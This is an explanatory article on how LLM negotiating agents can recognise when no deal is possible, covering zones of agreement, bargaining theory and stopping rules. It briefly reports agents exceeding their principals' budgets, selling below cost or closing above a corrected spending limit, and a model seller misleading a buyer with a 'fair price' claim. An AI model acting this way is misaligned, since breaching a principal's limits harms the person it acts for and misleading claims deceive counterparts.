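# Recognising when no deal is possible: how negotiating agents can know when to stop

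## What does it mean for a negotiation to have no possible deal?

A negotiation is a search for terms that every party prefers to walking away. Sometimes no such terms exist. For example, a buyer and a seller can both be honest, patient and skilled and still be unable to agree, because the most the buyer will pay is less than the least the seller will take. The right outcome is then to find this out early and stop without a deal. Economists have studied bargaining formally since John Nash's work of 1950, but the problem has lately become a practical one for software too. Researchers and companies now build bargaining agents on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and an agent that haggles on a person's behalf needs some way to tell whether a deal is impossible or just difficult to reach.

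An observer who knew both parties' limits could tell whether a deal was possible by subtracting one limit from the other. The parties can't do this because each knows only its own limit. The concepts are easiest to learn from the observer's point of view.

### One price, two limits

Suppose a buyer will pay at most 95 dollars for a used bicycle, and the seller will accept no less than 105. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst prices they will accept, which means a maximum for the buyer and a minimum for the seller.

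A party's reservation price usually comes from its outside option, which is what it gets if the talks end without agreement. Perhaps the buyer has seen an equally good bicycle in a shop for 95, and the seller has a neighbour who will pay 105. The buyer would then be worse off paying 96, and the seller would be worse off accepting 104. If the shop cuts its price to 90, the buyer's reservation price also falls to 90. Other limits have a simpler source, such as a budget set by an employer.

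The zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA, is the range of prices that both parties would accept. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the interval from the seller's reservation price, *s*, to the buyer's, *b*. It exists only if *b* is at least as large as *s*. If the seller will accept no less than 105 and the buyer will pay up to 115, the ZOPA runs from 105 to 115. A deal at 108 would leave the buyer 7 better off than no deal, and the seller 3 better off. Economists call these gains surplus. The joint surplus is 10 at every price in the zone, and the price only determines how the two parties share it.

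With the real limits, *b* − *s* is 95 − 105, or −10, so there is no ZOPA. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford benchmark for bargaining agents, calls the shortfall of 10 the infeasibility gap. No price can close it, because at a price *p* the buyer's surplus is 95 − *p* and the seller's is *p* − 105, which always add up to −10.

| Price | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Whose limit the price breaches |
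|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | +5 | −15 | seller's |
| 95 | 0 | −10 | seller's |
| 100 | −5 | −5 | both |
| 105 | −10 | 0 | buyer's |
| 110 | −15 | +5 | buyer's |

In the middle row, splitting the difference leaves both parties 5 worse off than walking away. This is easy to miss because splitting the difference looks fair and is often a reasonable way to finish when a ZOPA exists.

Zhang and colleagues score a deal that breaches a party's limit as an ordinary loss, so a buyer with a limit of 95 who pays 96 loses 1. The formal model of Bergemann and colleagues gives the same deal a utility of minus infinity, which in effect forbids it. The stricter version suits an agent that acts under instructions, because the limit belongs to somebody else and the agent has no right to exceed it, even slightly.

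### When the terms include more than a price

Most contracts settle more than a price, so whether a deal is possible depends on whole packages of terms. In *PieArena*, a benchmark built from business-school negotiation exercises, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) define the ZOPA as the set of complete agreements that every party prefers to its outside option. They require a strict preference because an indifferent party may well walk away to avoid the risk and effort. Bergemann and colleagues are more lenient. They would count a negotiation as feasible if the buyer's and seller's limits were both exactly 100, even though only one price would be acceptable and neither side would gain any surplus.

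No deal is possible if every package contains something that one party rules out absolutely, or if none of the tolerable packages beats both parties' outside options. An exercise called Site Purchase illustrates the first case. The buyer of a piece of land insists on complete freedom over its future use, while the seller will sell only if the present use continues. No sum of money would compensate either of them for giving way. A negotiator who looked only at price would still expect a deal, because their price limits overlap. Zhu and colleagues describe the typical failure as continued haggling over price, as though a higher offer could persuade a party to drop its requirement.

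Extra terms can also make a deal possible when price alone would not allow one. In the bicycle example, price is the only term and both limits stay fixed.

### Two opposite errors

Researchers who test bargaining agents run many separate negotiations, or episodes, and fix both reservation prices in advance. An episode is feasible if those prices leave a zone of possible agreement (ZOPA), and is otherwise a no-deal episode. One error an agent can make is a false agreement, a deal struck in a no-deal episode, which must breach at least one party's reservation price. The other is a missed deal, a feasible episode that ends without agreement.

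The share of negotiations that end in a deal mixes two errors, agreeing when no deal is possible and failing to agree when one is. Bergemann and colleagues draw their reservation prices so that a deal is feasible in about 65 per cent of episodes. A flawless pair of agents would therefore close about 65 negotiations in every 100, and a pair that closed 80 would have made at least 15 false agreements. In episodes where no deal is possible, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, the deal rate is the rate at which at least one agent breaches its limit.

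Zhang and colleagues therefore report agreement separately for feasible and no-deal episodes. Neither figure means much alone, because an agent that refuses everything never makes a false agreement, and one that accepts everything never misses a deal that is on offer. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, behaved much like the first in their tests, making no false agreements but closing only 52 per cent of its feasible episodes.

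### Three abilities

Avoiding false agreements is a much weaker ability than knowing when no deal is possible. Three abilities are involved, and they have different requirements.

- **Keeping to one's own limit** takes a comparison with a number the agent already has. The buyer of the bicycle asks whether a price is above 95 and needs no idea of the seller's position.
- **Recognising that no deal exists** takes an estimate of a number the agent never sees, in this case the seller's 105.
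- **Ending the talks** takes an act, such as calling the "quit" tool that Bergemann and colleagues give their agents.

A very simple program can do the first of these perfectly and the others not at all. For comparison with the language models, Zhang and colleagues ran hand-written rules that concede a fixed share of the remaining distance to their own reservation price with every offer. If the share is 30 per cent, a buyer who opens at 60 and a seller who opens at 140 make second offers of 70.50 and 129.50. By the tenth offer, the buyer is at 93.59 and the seller at 106.41. Neither can ever breach its limit, because each step covers only part of the remaining distance. The calculation also takes no account of the counterpart, meaning the other party from the agent's point of view. The two rules would therefore keep making ever smaller concessions until the rounds ran out. In the benchmark,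 such rules scored zero for false agreement, the best possible score.

The scoring of most tests hides this weakness. An episode in *TERMS-Bench* can end in five ways: the agent accepts, the counterpart accepts, the agent rejects and leaves, the counterpart walks away, or the rounds run out. The last three count as disagreement and score zero. An agent that recognised in round four that no deal was possible and left gets the same score as one that noticed nothing and kept negotiating until the counterpart walked away. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues also record agent-initiated exit, the share of no-deal episodes that the agent itself ends. Across the language models they tested, exits and reservation breaches varied independently.

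Agent-initiated exit is the most useful of these measures, though it does not quite measure recognition. At one point Zhang and colleagues describe it as the share of episodes in which the agent explicitly identifies infeasibility and rejects, but their formula counts every rejection, whatever the reason. An agent that quit every negotiation after three rounds would score perfectly. An agent can also recognise that no deal is possible and fail to act on it. Agents in the benchmark estimate the counterpart's reservation price each round, and a buyer with a limit of 95 might report an estimate of 105 in round four and still be making offers in round nine.

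False agreement is also a weak test because it misses cases where the agent goes past its own limit without reaching a deal. The simulated counterpart in *TERMS-Bench* never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so an agent buying the bicycle could reach a false agreement only by paying 105 or more. If it offered 97, it would already be past its limit, but the seller would refuse and the episode would end without a deal. Zhang and colleagues do catch this reservation breach, because they count any offer or acceptance worse than the agent's own reservation price as a violation, even if no deal follows.

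The Site Purchase exercise has a similar flaw. Zhu and colleagues use it to screen models before the main contest, and they want agents to recognise early that no deal is possible and exit in an orderly way. But the rule for passing is that every run ends in no deal, so two agents that haggled through all six permitted rounds without agreeing would satisfy it.

### What it costs to keep talking

Stopping early usually saves time and, for software, computing, since a language model has to process the growing conversation again for each new message. A scoring table that gives zero for disagreement, whenever it comes, doesn't reward that saving. In one extension of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues give each agent a cash balance, run a series of negotiations, and deduct a fixed charge per negotiation plus a charge for every round played. They eliminate any agent whose cash falls below zero.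 Suppose a round costs 50 cents. Ten fruitless rounds over the bicycle then cost 5 dollars, which is half the joint surplus in the version where the buyer would have paid 115, while leaving after three rounds would have cost 1.50.

Negotiators may also lose other opportunities while they talk. The neighbour with 105 dollars may buy a different bicycle, leaving the seller with a worse outside option. Long talks also reveal information. Someone who watches the buyer's offers rise from 60 to 93.59 dollars in shrinking steps can guess that the buyer's limit is about 95, even if the buyer never mentions it, and can use that guess next time.

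Each additional round also gives the counterpart another chance to plead, flatter or threaten, and the agent another chance to breach its limit under pressure. If, for illustration, an agent had a 1 per cent chance of breaching its limit in any given round, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach would be about 10 per cent over ten rounds and 26 per cent over thirty. The three abilities are therefore not separate in practice, because an agent that is slow to leave has to hold to its limit for more rounds.

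### Bargaining on someone else's behalf

A negotiating agent spends the money of its principal, the person or firm it acts for, and may do so with nobody watching. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had buyer and seller agents negotiate over real cars, electronic devices and properties. They gave the buyers budgets at five levels, the lowest of which was 80 per cent of the seller's wholesale cost. At that level, a seller whose cost was 100 faced a buyer with 80 to spend, an infeasibility gap of 20. Both sides had instructions to reject any deal outside their limits. Across the whole experiment, some buyer agents still overspent their budgets, some seller agents sold below cost, and some pairs got stuck in long loops without reaching agreement. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence of how often current agents do these things,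 but they show that the same set-up can produce both bad deals and endless negotiation. The study also recorded any negotiation that reached its cap of 30 rounds as a rejection, so its rejection figures don't distinguish agents that gave up from agents that never stopped.

When an agent negotiates on someone's behalf, its limit can also change during the negotiation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorises a procurement agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars on server hardware. Several days into the negotiation, the company realises that it meant 10,000 and corrects the figure in its systems. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes above the corrected limit, and the company is left with the marketplace's dispute process. Had the seller's minimum been 15,000, the correction would have made a deal impossible,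 and nothing in the seller's offers would have shown it. The paper proposes that the agent ask for confirmation before it commits and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. These measures would guard against a false agreement, but they wouldn't stop an agent that respects the new limit from continuing to bargain when no deal is possible.

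## Why can the two sides not simply find out whether a deal exists?

The two sides cannot reliably find out by stating their limits and comparing them, because each can get a better price by misstating its own. In the bicycle example, the buyer's limit is 115 dollars and the seller's is 105. If both state their true limits and split the difference, the price is 110 and each gains 5. But if the buyer claims a limit of 107 and the seller is truthful, the buyer pays 106 and gains 9. The seller has the same reason to claim more than 105. If the buyer claims 107 and the seller claims 112, their stated limits don't overlap, so no deal seems possible even though one is.

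A side that discloses its limit while the other keeps quiet can be exploited. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user hopes to pay 500 dollars but would go to 1,000. The agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned it would know how much more to demand. Designers therefore tell agents to keep their limits secret. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, instruct their buyer agents not to mention the reservation price in any message.

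Because each side keeps its limit secret, neither can check what the other says about it. A seller who would take 90 can say "I can't go below 105" as easily as one who would not. Language models also mislead when they bargain. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models bargained over groceries, and in one exchange a seller with a limit of 1.29 dollars offered 1.95 as a "fair price". A judge model scored honesty from 0 to 4, with 1 meaning misleading but technically true. Agents given both limits, when their counterpart was given only its own, averaged between 1.01 and 1.26.

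### How much a rational bargainer shades

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, reduced the problem to a single round of sealed offers. The buyer submits a bid and the seller submits an ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, they don't trade. Each side knows its own reservation price (the buyer's value *v*, the seller's cost *c*) and treats the other's as a random draw. In the standard example, each price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

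A buyer who raises its bid, *b*, a little wins some additional deals, each worth *v* − *b*. It also pays more, by half the increase, in every deal it would have made anyway. At *b* = *v* the additional deals are worth nothing and only the extra cost remains, so a buyer with any prospect of trading bids less than its value. If sellers' asks are spread evenly from 1/4 upwards, the two effects balance where *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives a bid of

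*b* = (2/3)*v* + 1/12.

The same reasoning for a seller facing such buyers gives an ask of (2/3)*c* + 1/4, and these asks do start at 1/4. The two formulas therefore form an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own formula. The bid reaches the ask only if (2/3)(*v* − *c*) is at least 1/6, so trade happens only if the gain, *v* − *c*, is at least 1/4.

The traders lose every deal with a smaller gain. These deals make up 44 per cent of the cases in which a deal is possible, but each is worth little, so the traders still realise 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible gains. If 0 stands for 50 dollars and 1 for 150 dollars, the threshold is 25 dollars. The seller's limit is 105 dollars in each row below.

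| Buyer's limit | Deal possible? | Bid | Ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | no, the gap is 10 | 88.33 | 111.67 | no trade |
| 115 | yes, the surplus is 10 | 101.67 | 111.67 | no trade |
| 135 | yes, the surplus is 30 | 115.00 | 111.67 | trade at 113.33 |

Whether the buyer's limit is 95 or 115, the seller asks 111.67 and no trade follows. The seller can infer only that the buyer's limit is below 130. Every limit from 50 to 130 is still equally likely, and those from 105 upwards would allow a deal, so the chance that a deal exists is 25 in 80, or 31 per cent. A seller who now leaves for good misses a deal 31 per cent of the time, and one who stays wastes its time in the other 69 per cent. A narrow ZOPA and a narrow infeasibility gap produce the same behaviour here, so any stopping rule based on that behaviour will sometimes err.

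Opening the envelopes afterwards would not solve the problem. A seller who saw the bid of 101.67 could work the formula backwards, arrive at 115 and propose a new price, but a buyer who expected this would have bid less to begin with, so the formula would no longer hold.

Bargaining over several rounds gives each side more information, though early offers can be poor evidence. In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that didn't know their counterpart's limit made opening offers beyond it in about two-thirds of trials. A deal was possible in all of those trials, and the agents nearly always reached one. An opening offer beyond the other side's limit is therefore weak evidence that no deal exists.

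The figure of 84 per cent depends on both sides using the linear formulas, but they could use other strategies. If every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks 1, no trade ever happens, yet nobody can gain by changing their offer alone. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes uncountably many equilibria, whose efficiency ranges from the best attainable down to zero. People seem to avoid the worst of them. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight laboratory experiments in which subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade and behaved roughly as the linear formulas predict.

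### No set of rules removes the problem

One might hope that a cleverer procedure would save the small deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can, under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own value, and the two values are statistically independent.
- Each value can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
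- Both sides are risk neutral, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they hold the object.
- Taking part is voluntary, so each side, knowing its own value, must expect not to lose by it.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The proof can cover every procedure at once because of the revelation principle. For any procedure, a coordinator could ask both sides for their values, work out what each would have done in equilibrium, and impose the resulting outcome. Neither side would then have a reason to lie, because the coordinator already shades each side's offers as that side would have done itself. The proof therefore only needs to show that no procedure in which both sides report honestly is fully efficient.

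In the example with values between 0 and 1, the theorem implies that the average gain among completed deals must be at least 1/2 under any rules. The average among all possible deals is only 1/3, so some possible deals must fail, and these offer smaller gains on average than the completed ones. The linear equilibrium of the sealed-bid game meets the bound exactly, so no other procedure achieves higher expected gains.

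An outsider could fix this by subsidising the trade. The buyer would pay the seller's reported cost, and the seller would receive the buyer's reported value. Neither side's report would then affect its own price, so each would do best to report honestly. However, with the buyer at 115 and the seller at 105, the buyer pays 105, the seller receives 115, and the outsider loses 10. The average subsidy is 1/6 per negotiation, which equals the entire expected gain from trade.

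The theorem does not mean that most deals fail. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure secures at least half of the possible gains, whatever the distributions of the two values, and that no higher guarantee holds in general. According to the survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), any fixed price between the seller's median value and the buyer's also secures at least half of the gains, provided the seller's median is no higher than the buyer's. A take-it-or-leave-it price of 100 for the bicycle would secure 75 per cent of the gains. Neither side would have a reason to lie, because its answer couldn't change the price, but the seller at 105 would refuse, and its deal with the buyer at 115 would still be lost.

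The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 completes every worthwhile deal, and the theorem fails because neither side's value can lie between its two possible values. It also fails if the seller's and buyer's ranges of possible values don't overlap. Miceli-Barone and colleagues drew sellers' limits for a kilogram of rice from 1.20 to 2.10 dollars and buyers' from 2.10 to 3.00, so a price of 2.10 would always have worked. Garratt and Pycia (2014) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade can be possible if the value of money depends on whether one holds the object. Larger markets also lose less of the gains from trade. The survey describes a mechanism that, with *k* profitable trades available, secures at least a share 1 − 1/*k* of the gains,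 which guarantees 90 per cent for ten trades but nothing for a single pair.

The theorem means that a missed deal in a test of bargaining agents isn't always a sign of poor skill. Bergemann and colleagues cite it as context for their finding that even the strongest agents leave some gains unrealised. But the theorem can't show how many of those losses were unavoidable, because it describes agents that play an equilibrium, and language models may not. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues told only one side the other's limit, the uninformed side took the larger share of the surplus, the reverse of what theory predicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both roles, uninformed buyers took 70 per cent.

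### What a second chance changes

If understated claims can make a possible deal look impossible, it may help to let the parties try again. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare a strict rule with a tolerant one. Two software agents have compatible goals, and both know what each goal would cost to achieve alone. The highest cost each agent would accept, called its worth, is private. Both declare a worth before they negotiate, and a lower declaration means a smaller share of the joint cost. If both declare less than the cost of acting alone, the strict rule ends the encounter, while the tolerant rule lets them negotiate using the declared figures.

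Suppose two neighbours each need a drain. A separate drain costs 10, and a shared one costs 12 in total. If a drain is really worth 12 to one neighbour and 11 to the other, each would build one even without the other. But if both declare a value of 9 to reduce their shares, the strict rule leaves them with no agreement. The tolerant rule gives them a second chance. Their declarations add up to 18, which is more than the 12 a shared drain costs, so they share one at 6 each.

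Now suppose the drain is worth 8 to one neighbour and 7 to the other. Neither would build alone, but together they would pay up to 15 for a drain that costs 12. The strict rule always fails here, since neither can declare 10 without exceeding its limit. If both declare honestly, the tolerant rule splits the surplus of 3 equally, and they pay 6.50 and 5.50. But if the second neighbour expects the first to declare 8, it can declare 4 and pay only 4. If the first reasons in the same way and declares 5, the declarations add up to 9, and the tolerant rule fails too.

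Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that the strict rule is more stable and the tolerant one more efficient, and that neither makes honesty the best strategy. They add that agents may rarely exploit the tolerant rule, because an agent must know the other's worth to understate its own safely. Still, a counterpart that expects a second chance risks less by making a low first claim. A negotiator that never treats a refusal as final will reach some deals that understatement had hidden, but it will also face more refusals that aren't genuine.

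### Telling a neutral party

Another remedy is for both sides to give their limits in confidence to a neutral party, which announces only whether they overlap. If both sides report honestly, a "no" ends a hopeless negotiation at once and reveals little else. After a "yes", the buyer, whose limit is 115, learns only that the seller's limit is no higher than 115, and still has good reason to haggle. The theorem applies here too, because the reports and the haggling together form a bargaining procedure. Some possible deals must still fail, either when the two sides report their limits or when they haggle.

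Erdogan and colleagues tested this idea for cases where the answer is "yes". They told pairs of identical language models either that a profitable price existed or exactly what both limits were, and scored the outcomes from 0 for no agreement to 1 for an equal split. With up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.71 when told only that a profitable price existed and 0.83 when told the exact limits, while Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Telling agents only that a deal exists can therefore work better than revealing the limits, depending on the model. All 15 pairs of limits allowed a deal, so the experiment did not test whether agents would stop on hearing "no".

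Whether the parties would report their limits honestly depends on what happens after the announcement. If a "no" ends the talks, a buyer whose limit is 115 but who reports 100 will lose the deal with a seller whose limit is 105. If the talks can continue, the same false report lets the buyer learn, at little risk, that the seller's limit is above 100. If the seller's limit is known to be between 50 and 150, a buyer allowed to ask repeatedly could halve the range each time and find the limit to within a dollar in seven questions. To prevent this, the neutral party would have to answer only once and the parties would have to treat its answer as final, which is hard to enforce when both are free to go on talking.

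If the neutral party also sets the price, say at the midpoint of the two reports, the buyer and seller are back in the sealed-bid game and will shade their reports as before. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, in the example with values from 0 to 1, the neutral party can make honesty worthwhile only by refusing any trade with a gain below 1/4. On the bicycle scale, it would have to turn away the buyer at 115 and the seller at 105 even though both told the truth. A broker that sets the terms to maximise its own profit refuses any trade with a gain below 1/2, which loses half of the possible gains.

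*Settlement Escrows* (Miller and Gertner, 1994) proposed a version for lawsuits in which a court clerk holds secret offers from both sides and settles the case at the midpoint if they cross. Otherwise the clerk says nothing, even about whether the other side made an offer. A defendant who made a hopelessly low offer learns nothing from the silence, but one who offered enough to satisfy a plaintiff with a weak case will infer that the plaintiff's case is strong. In the paper's model, the secrecy makes both sides more willing to submit reasonable offers, and more cases settle. But the parties may continue to bargain afterwards, so the clerk's silence means only that these two offers didn't cross.

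Cryptography could in principle take the clerk's place and compare two numbers without showing them to anyone, but it would not stop either side from entering a false limit. An agent's bargaining behaviour can also reveal a limit that the encryption protects, which *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) calls a side channel. Even when a procedure rewards honesty, a language model may not be honest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 trials, and another in only one.

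## When should a negotiator who is unsure stop?

A negotiator who can't be sure whether a deal exists can still decide sensibly when to leave, by estimating the chance that one exists and then weighing the likely gain from another round against the time and money it would take. An agent can do one step well and the other badly. One that correctly puts the chance at 2 per cent may be right to stay if talking takes no time or money, and one that puts it at 40 per cent may be right to leave if each round takes a lot of either.

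### Estimating the other side's limit

Even guarded negotiators reveal something about their limits through their offers. Cramton, in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, argues that bargainers who doubt whether trade is worthwhile have to communicate some of their private information before they can agree. The simplest way to use that information is to extrapolate from the offers made so far.

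A buyer with a limit of 100 dollars hears three asking prices in turn: 130, 122 and 117. The seller has come down by 8 and then by 5, so the second concession was 0.625 times the first. If the seller gives up a constant share of the distance to its limit each time, as the hand-written rules described earlier do, its concessions will keep shrinking by that factor. The next three would be about 3.1, 2.0 and 1.2, and all the remaining concessions together would come to

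5 × 0.625 / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 8.3.

The asks therefore approach 117 − 8.3, or about 108.7. On this reading there is no ZOPA, and the infeasibility gap is 8.7.

The estimate could be wrong, so the buyer needs a probability. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, and the buyer initially thought every seller's limit in the relevant range equally likely (a flat prior). The buyer's limit of 100 is then 2.17 standard deviations below the estimate, and the chance that the seller's limit is below 100 is about 1.5 per cent. If the estimate had been 102, the best guess would still be that no deal exists, but the distance would be only half a standard deviation and the chance that the guess is wrong about 31 per cent.

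A buyer who knows the market can improve on a flat prior. Bayes' rule weights each possible limit by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the offers. If similar sellers usually have limits around 95, with a standard deviation of 10, the two chances rise to about 3 and 39 per cent. The prior makes little difference here because the offers are assumed to be much more precise than the market knowledge.

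That assumption is optimistic. The same calculation would have put the seller's limit at 98 if the third ask had been 116, making a deal look likely, and at 114 if it had been 118. Three asks can give an error as small as 4 only if each follows the pattern to within about a third of a dollar. More asks would help if the seller keeps to one pattern.

Even an honest seller may not concede a constant share of the remaining distance. The simulated counterparts that Zhang and colleagues built typically concede about 26 per cent, with random noise, but the share also depends on the counterpart's stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive, and on what the agent has just done. In one setting, an aggressive seller of average urgency concedes 16 per cent when the buyer's offers are not moving, but only 7 per cent when the buyer has recently been raising its offers by 5 per cent of the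 permitted price range each round. The seller's asks then flatten out well above its limit because the buyer has been generous.

Other sellers concede late. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes a family of "Boulware" tactics, in which a seller holds its price until time has almost run out and then drops to its reservation price. A seller with a reservation price of 90 that opened at 130 and used one of these tactics could still be asking 128.75 halfway through the time allowed and about 117 with a fifth of the time left, before reaching 90 at the deadline. A buyer with a reservation price of 100 who left at the halfway point would miss a deal with a joint surplus of 10.

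When a negotiation covers several terms, concessions may be hard to see. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) reports that in the 2011 round of an annual competition between negotiating programs, only 25 per cent of moves improved on the previous bid for the recipient. A program might be steadily lowering its demands, but it didn't know the recipient's preferences, so its bids looked almost random to the recipient.

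A strategic seller can also fake the pattern. A seller with a limit of 90 could ask 130, 122, 117 and then 113.9, just as a seller with a limit of 108.7 would. The same temptation to misstate a limit makes the sealed-bid game inefficient. Slow concessions can still be informative if delay hurts some sellers more than others. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Cramton constructs an equilibrium in which bargainers show strength by waiting before they make an offer. Those who expect large gains from trade are more impatient, so they concede earlier. This signal depends on bargainers losing something by waiting, so a software agent that loses nothing could freely imitate a strong bargainer. The figures of 1.5 and 31 per cent therefore depend on a model of the seller. A careful buyer would move both figures towards its beliefs from before the talks, and would move them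 further the more it suspected a bluff.

### What another offer is worth

With an estimate in hand, the buyer has three possible moves. It can accept the current ask, quit, or make another offer. Zhang and colleagues set out the value of each so that they can calculate the best possible play against their simulated counterparts. For a buyer with limit *L* who faces an ask of *a*, and who gets zero if the talks fail:

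- Accepting is worth *L* − *a*.
- Quitting is worth 0.
- Offering a price *p* is worth *A* × (*L* − *p*) + *C* × *V*′.

*A* is the chance that the seller accepts *p*, *C* is the chance that it makes a counter-offer instead, and *V*′ is what the buyer can then expect from its best move in the next round. If the seller does neither, it walks away, and the buyer gets zero. The buyer chooses the most valuable of the three moves. The calculation starts at the last round and works backwards, because *V*′ is zero when no rounds remain.

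All three quantities depend on the seller's hidden limit, so the buyer has to calculate an offer's value separately for each possible limit and then average the results, rather than multiply average chances together. For example, a seller that answers an offer of 98 with a counter-offer is more likely than before to have a limit above 98, and the buyer must account for that when it values the next round.

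The equation subtracts nothing for an extra round, so quitting is never better than making another offer within the buyer's limit. If *p* is within that limit, *L* − *p* can't be negative. *V*′ can't be negative either, because the buyer will be free to quit next round. Another such offer is therefore worth at least zero, while quitting is worth exactly zero. The two are equal when no chance of a profitable deal remains. If the chance is 1.5 per cent, or even a hundredth of that, the buyer does strictly better by making another suitable offer.

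In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the counterpart may walk out from the middle of the episode onwards if the agent's offer is beyond the counterpart's limit. The benchmark's designers describe this as a way to prevent agents from continuing without risk. It works when a deal is possible, since an agent that persists with very low offers may lose a deal it could have had. In a no-deal episode, however, every ending without a deal scores zero, so an agent that haggles until the last round scores the same as one that stops early.

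The result holds even if disagreement isn't worth zero, as long as its value stays the same over time. In *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) model a negotiator with a fixed alternative to fall back on, and state that stopping early is irrational if bids cost nothing. In their example, Bo wants to have dinner with Ace and can propose one of three restaurants. If they don't agree on one, Bo eats a meal from the freezer, which is worth 0.2.

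| Proposal | Worth to Bo | Chance that Ace accepts | Value without the freezer meal | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

If Bo has time for only one proposal, Bo should suggest fast food if the alternative is nothing, but sushi if there is a meal in the freezer. The freezer meal, Bo's outside option, makes Bo bolder but gives Bo no reason to stop. Giving up at once is worth 0.2, while proposing sushi is worth 0.34. Every extra proposal that Bo prefers to the freezer meal adds value. Proposing Italian if sushi is refused raises the value to 0.44, and proposing fast food if Italian is also refused raises it to 0.48.

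So a rational exit requires a cost that the negotiator bears even if no deal follows. Economists often represent impatience by discounting, which makes a gain worth, say, 10 per cent less with each round of delay. That can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss. *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, another paper by Cramton, models bargaining in which only the buyer's value is private. With discounting alone, nobody ever terminates the negotiation. When there are also transaction costs, the parties trade immediately, trade after a delay or terminate immediately, depending on how large the gains from trade are relative to those costs. A designer who wants an agent to leave hopeless talks therefore has to charge it for each round or impose some other loss that doesn't depend on a deal.

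### A stopping rule that looks one round ahead

The full value equation is laborious to solve, but a simple approximation asks only whether the next round will pay for itself. Let *q* be the chance that a deal exists, *c* the chance that the next round closes it if it does, *s* the surplus the buyer would then expect, and *k* the cost of the round. The buyer should continue if

*q* × *c* × *s* > *k*.

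If the expected surplus is 2 and the chance of closing is 50 per cent, *c* × *s* equals 1, so the expected gain from a round numerically equals the chance that a deal exists.

| Estimate of seller's limit | Chance of a deal | Expected gain from a round | If a round costs 0.1 | If a round costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108.7 | 1.5% | 0.015 | stop | stop |
| 102 | 31% | 0.31 | continue | stop |

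The buyer who estimates the seller's limit at 108.7 should stop whether a round costs 0.1 or 0.5, but should continue if it costs only a cent. The evidence alone doesn't settle whether the buyer who estimates 102 should stop. At a cost of 0.1, the break-even chance of a deal is 10 per cent, which corresponds to an estimate of about 105. At 0.5, the buyer should leave unless a deal is more likely than not.

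A surplus of 2 is optimistic in both rows, because any ZOPA that exists when the estimate lies above the buyer's limit is probably narrow. Under the bell curve used here, its average width would be about 2.6 dollars for an estimate of 102 and 1.4 for an estimate of 108.7, and the buyer would have to share that with the seller. An equal split would lower the expected gain in the second row from 0.31 to about 0.20. The decisions in the table stay the same, but the example shows why *q* and *s* tend to fall together, since evidence that a deal is unlikely is usually also evidence that it would be worth little.

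Waiting can also damage the outside option. Suppose the buyer's limit is 100 because a shop sells an equivalent bicycle at that price, and in each round there is a 5 per cent chance that the shop sells out and leaves the buyer 6 dollars worse off. The expected loss per round, *d*, is 0.3. The buyer suffers it only if the round fails to produce a deal, so the condition for continuing becomes

*q* × *c* × *s* > *k* + (1 − *q* × *c*) × *d*.

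For the buyer with a 31 per cent chance and a cost of 0.1, the right-hand side is now about 0.35, more than the expected gain of 0.31. The decaying outside option changes the decision from continuing to stopping, even though the seller's behaviour is the same.

The buyer should apply the rule again after every round, because a refusal is also evidence. If the seller would accept an offer half the time when a deal is possible, each refusal halves the odds that one is possible. Leaving aside anything the seller's new asks reveal, the chance of a possible deal falls from 31 per cent to 18 after one refusal, 10 after two and 5 after three. At a cost of 0.1, the buyer should make two more offers. A third is worth almost exactly what it costs, and a fourth isn't worth making. The rule limits how long the buyer persists without fixing the number of rounds, and the buyer stops sooner when the initial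 evidence is worse.

### What the one-round rule ignores

If the surplus and the chance of closing stay constant and every refusal makes a deal less likely, a negotiator can decide correctly whether to stop by looking only one round ahead, because a round that isn't worth holding now won't become worth holding later. This rule goes wrong when later rounds could be better than the next one.

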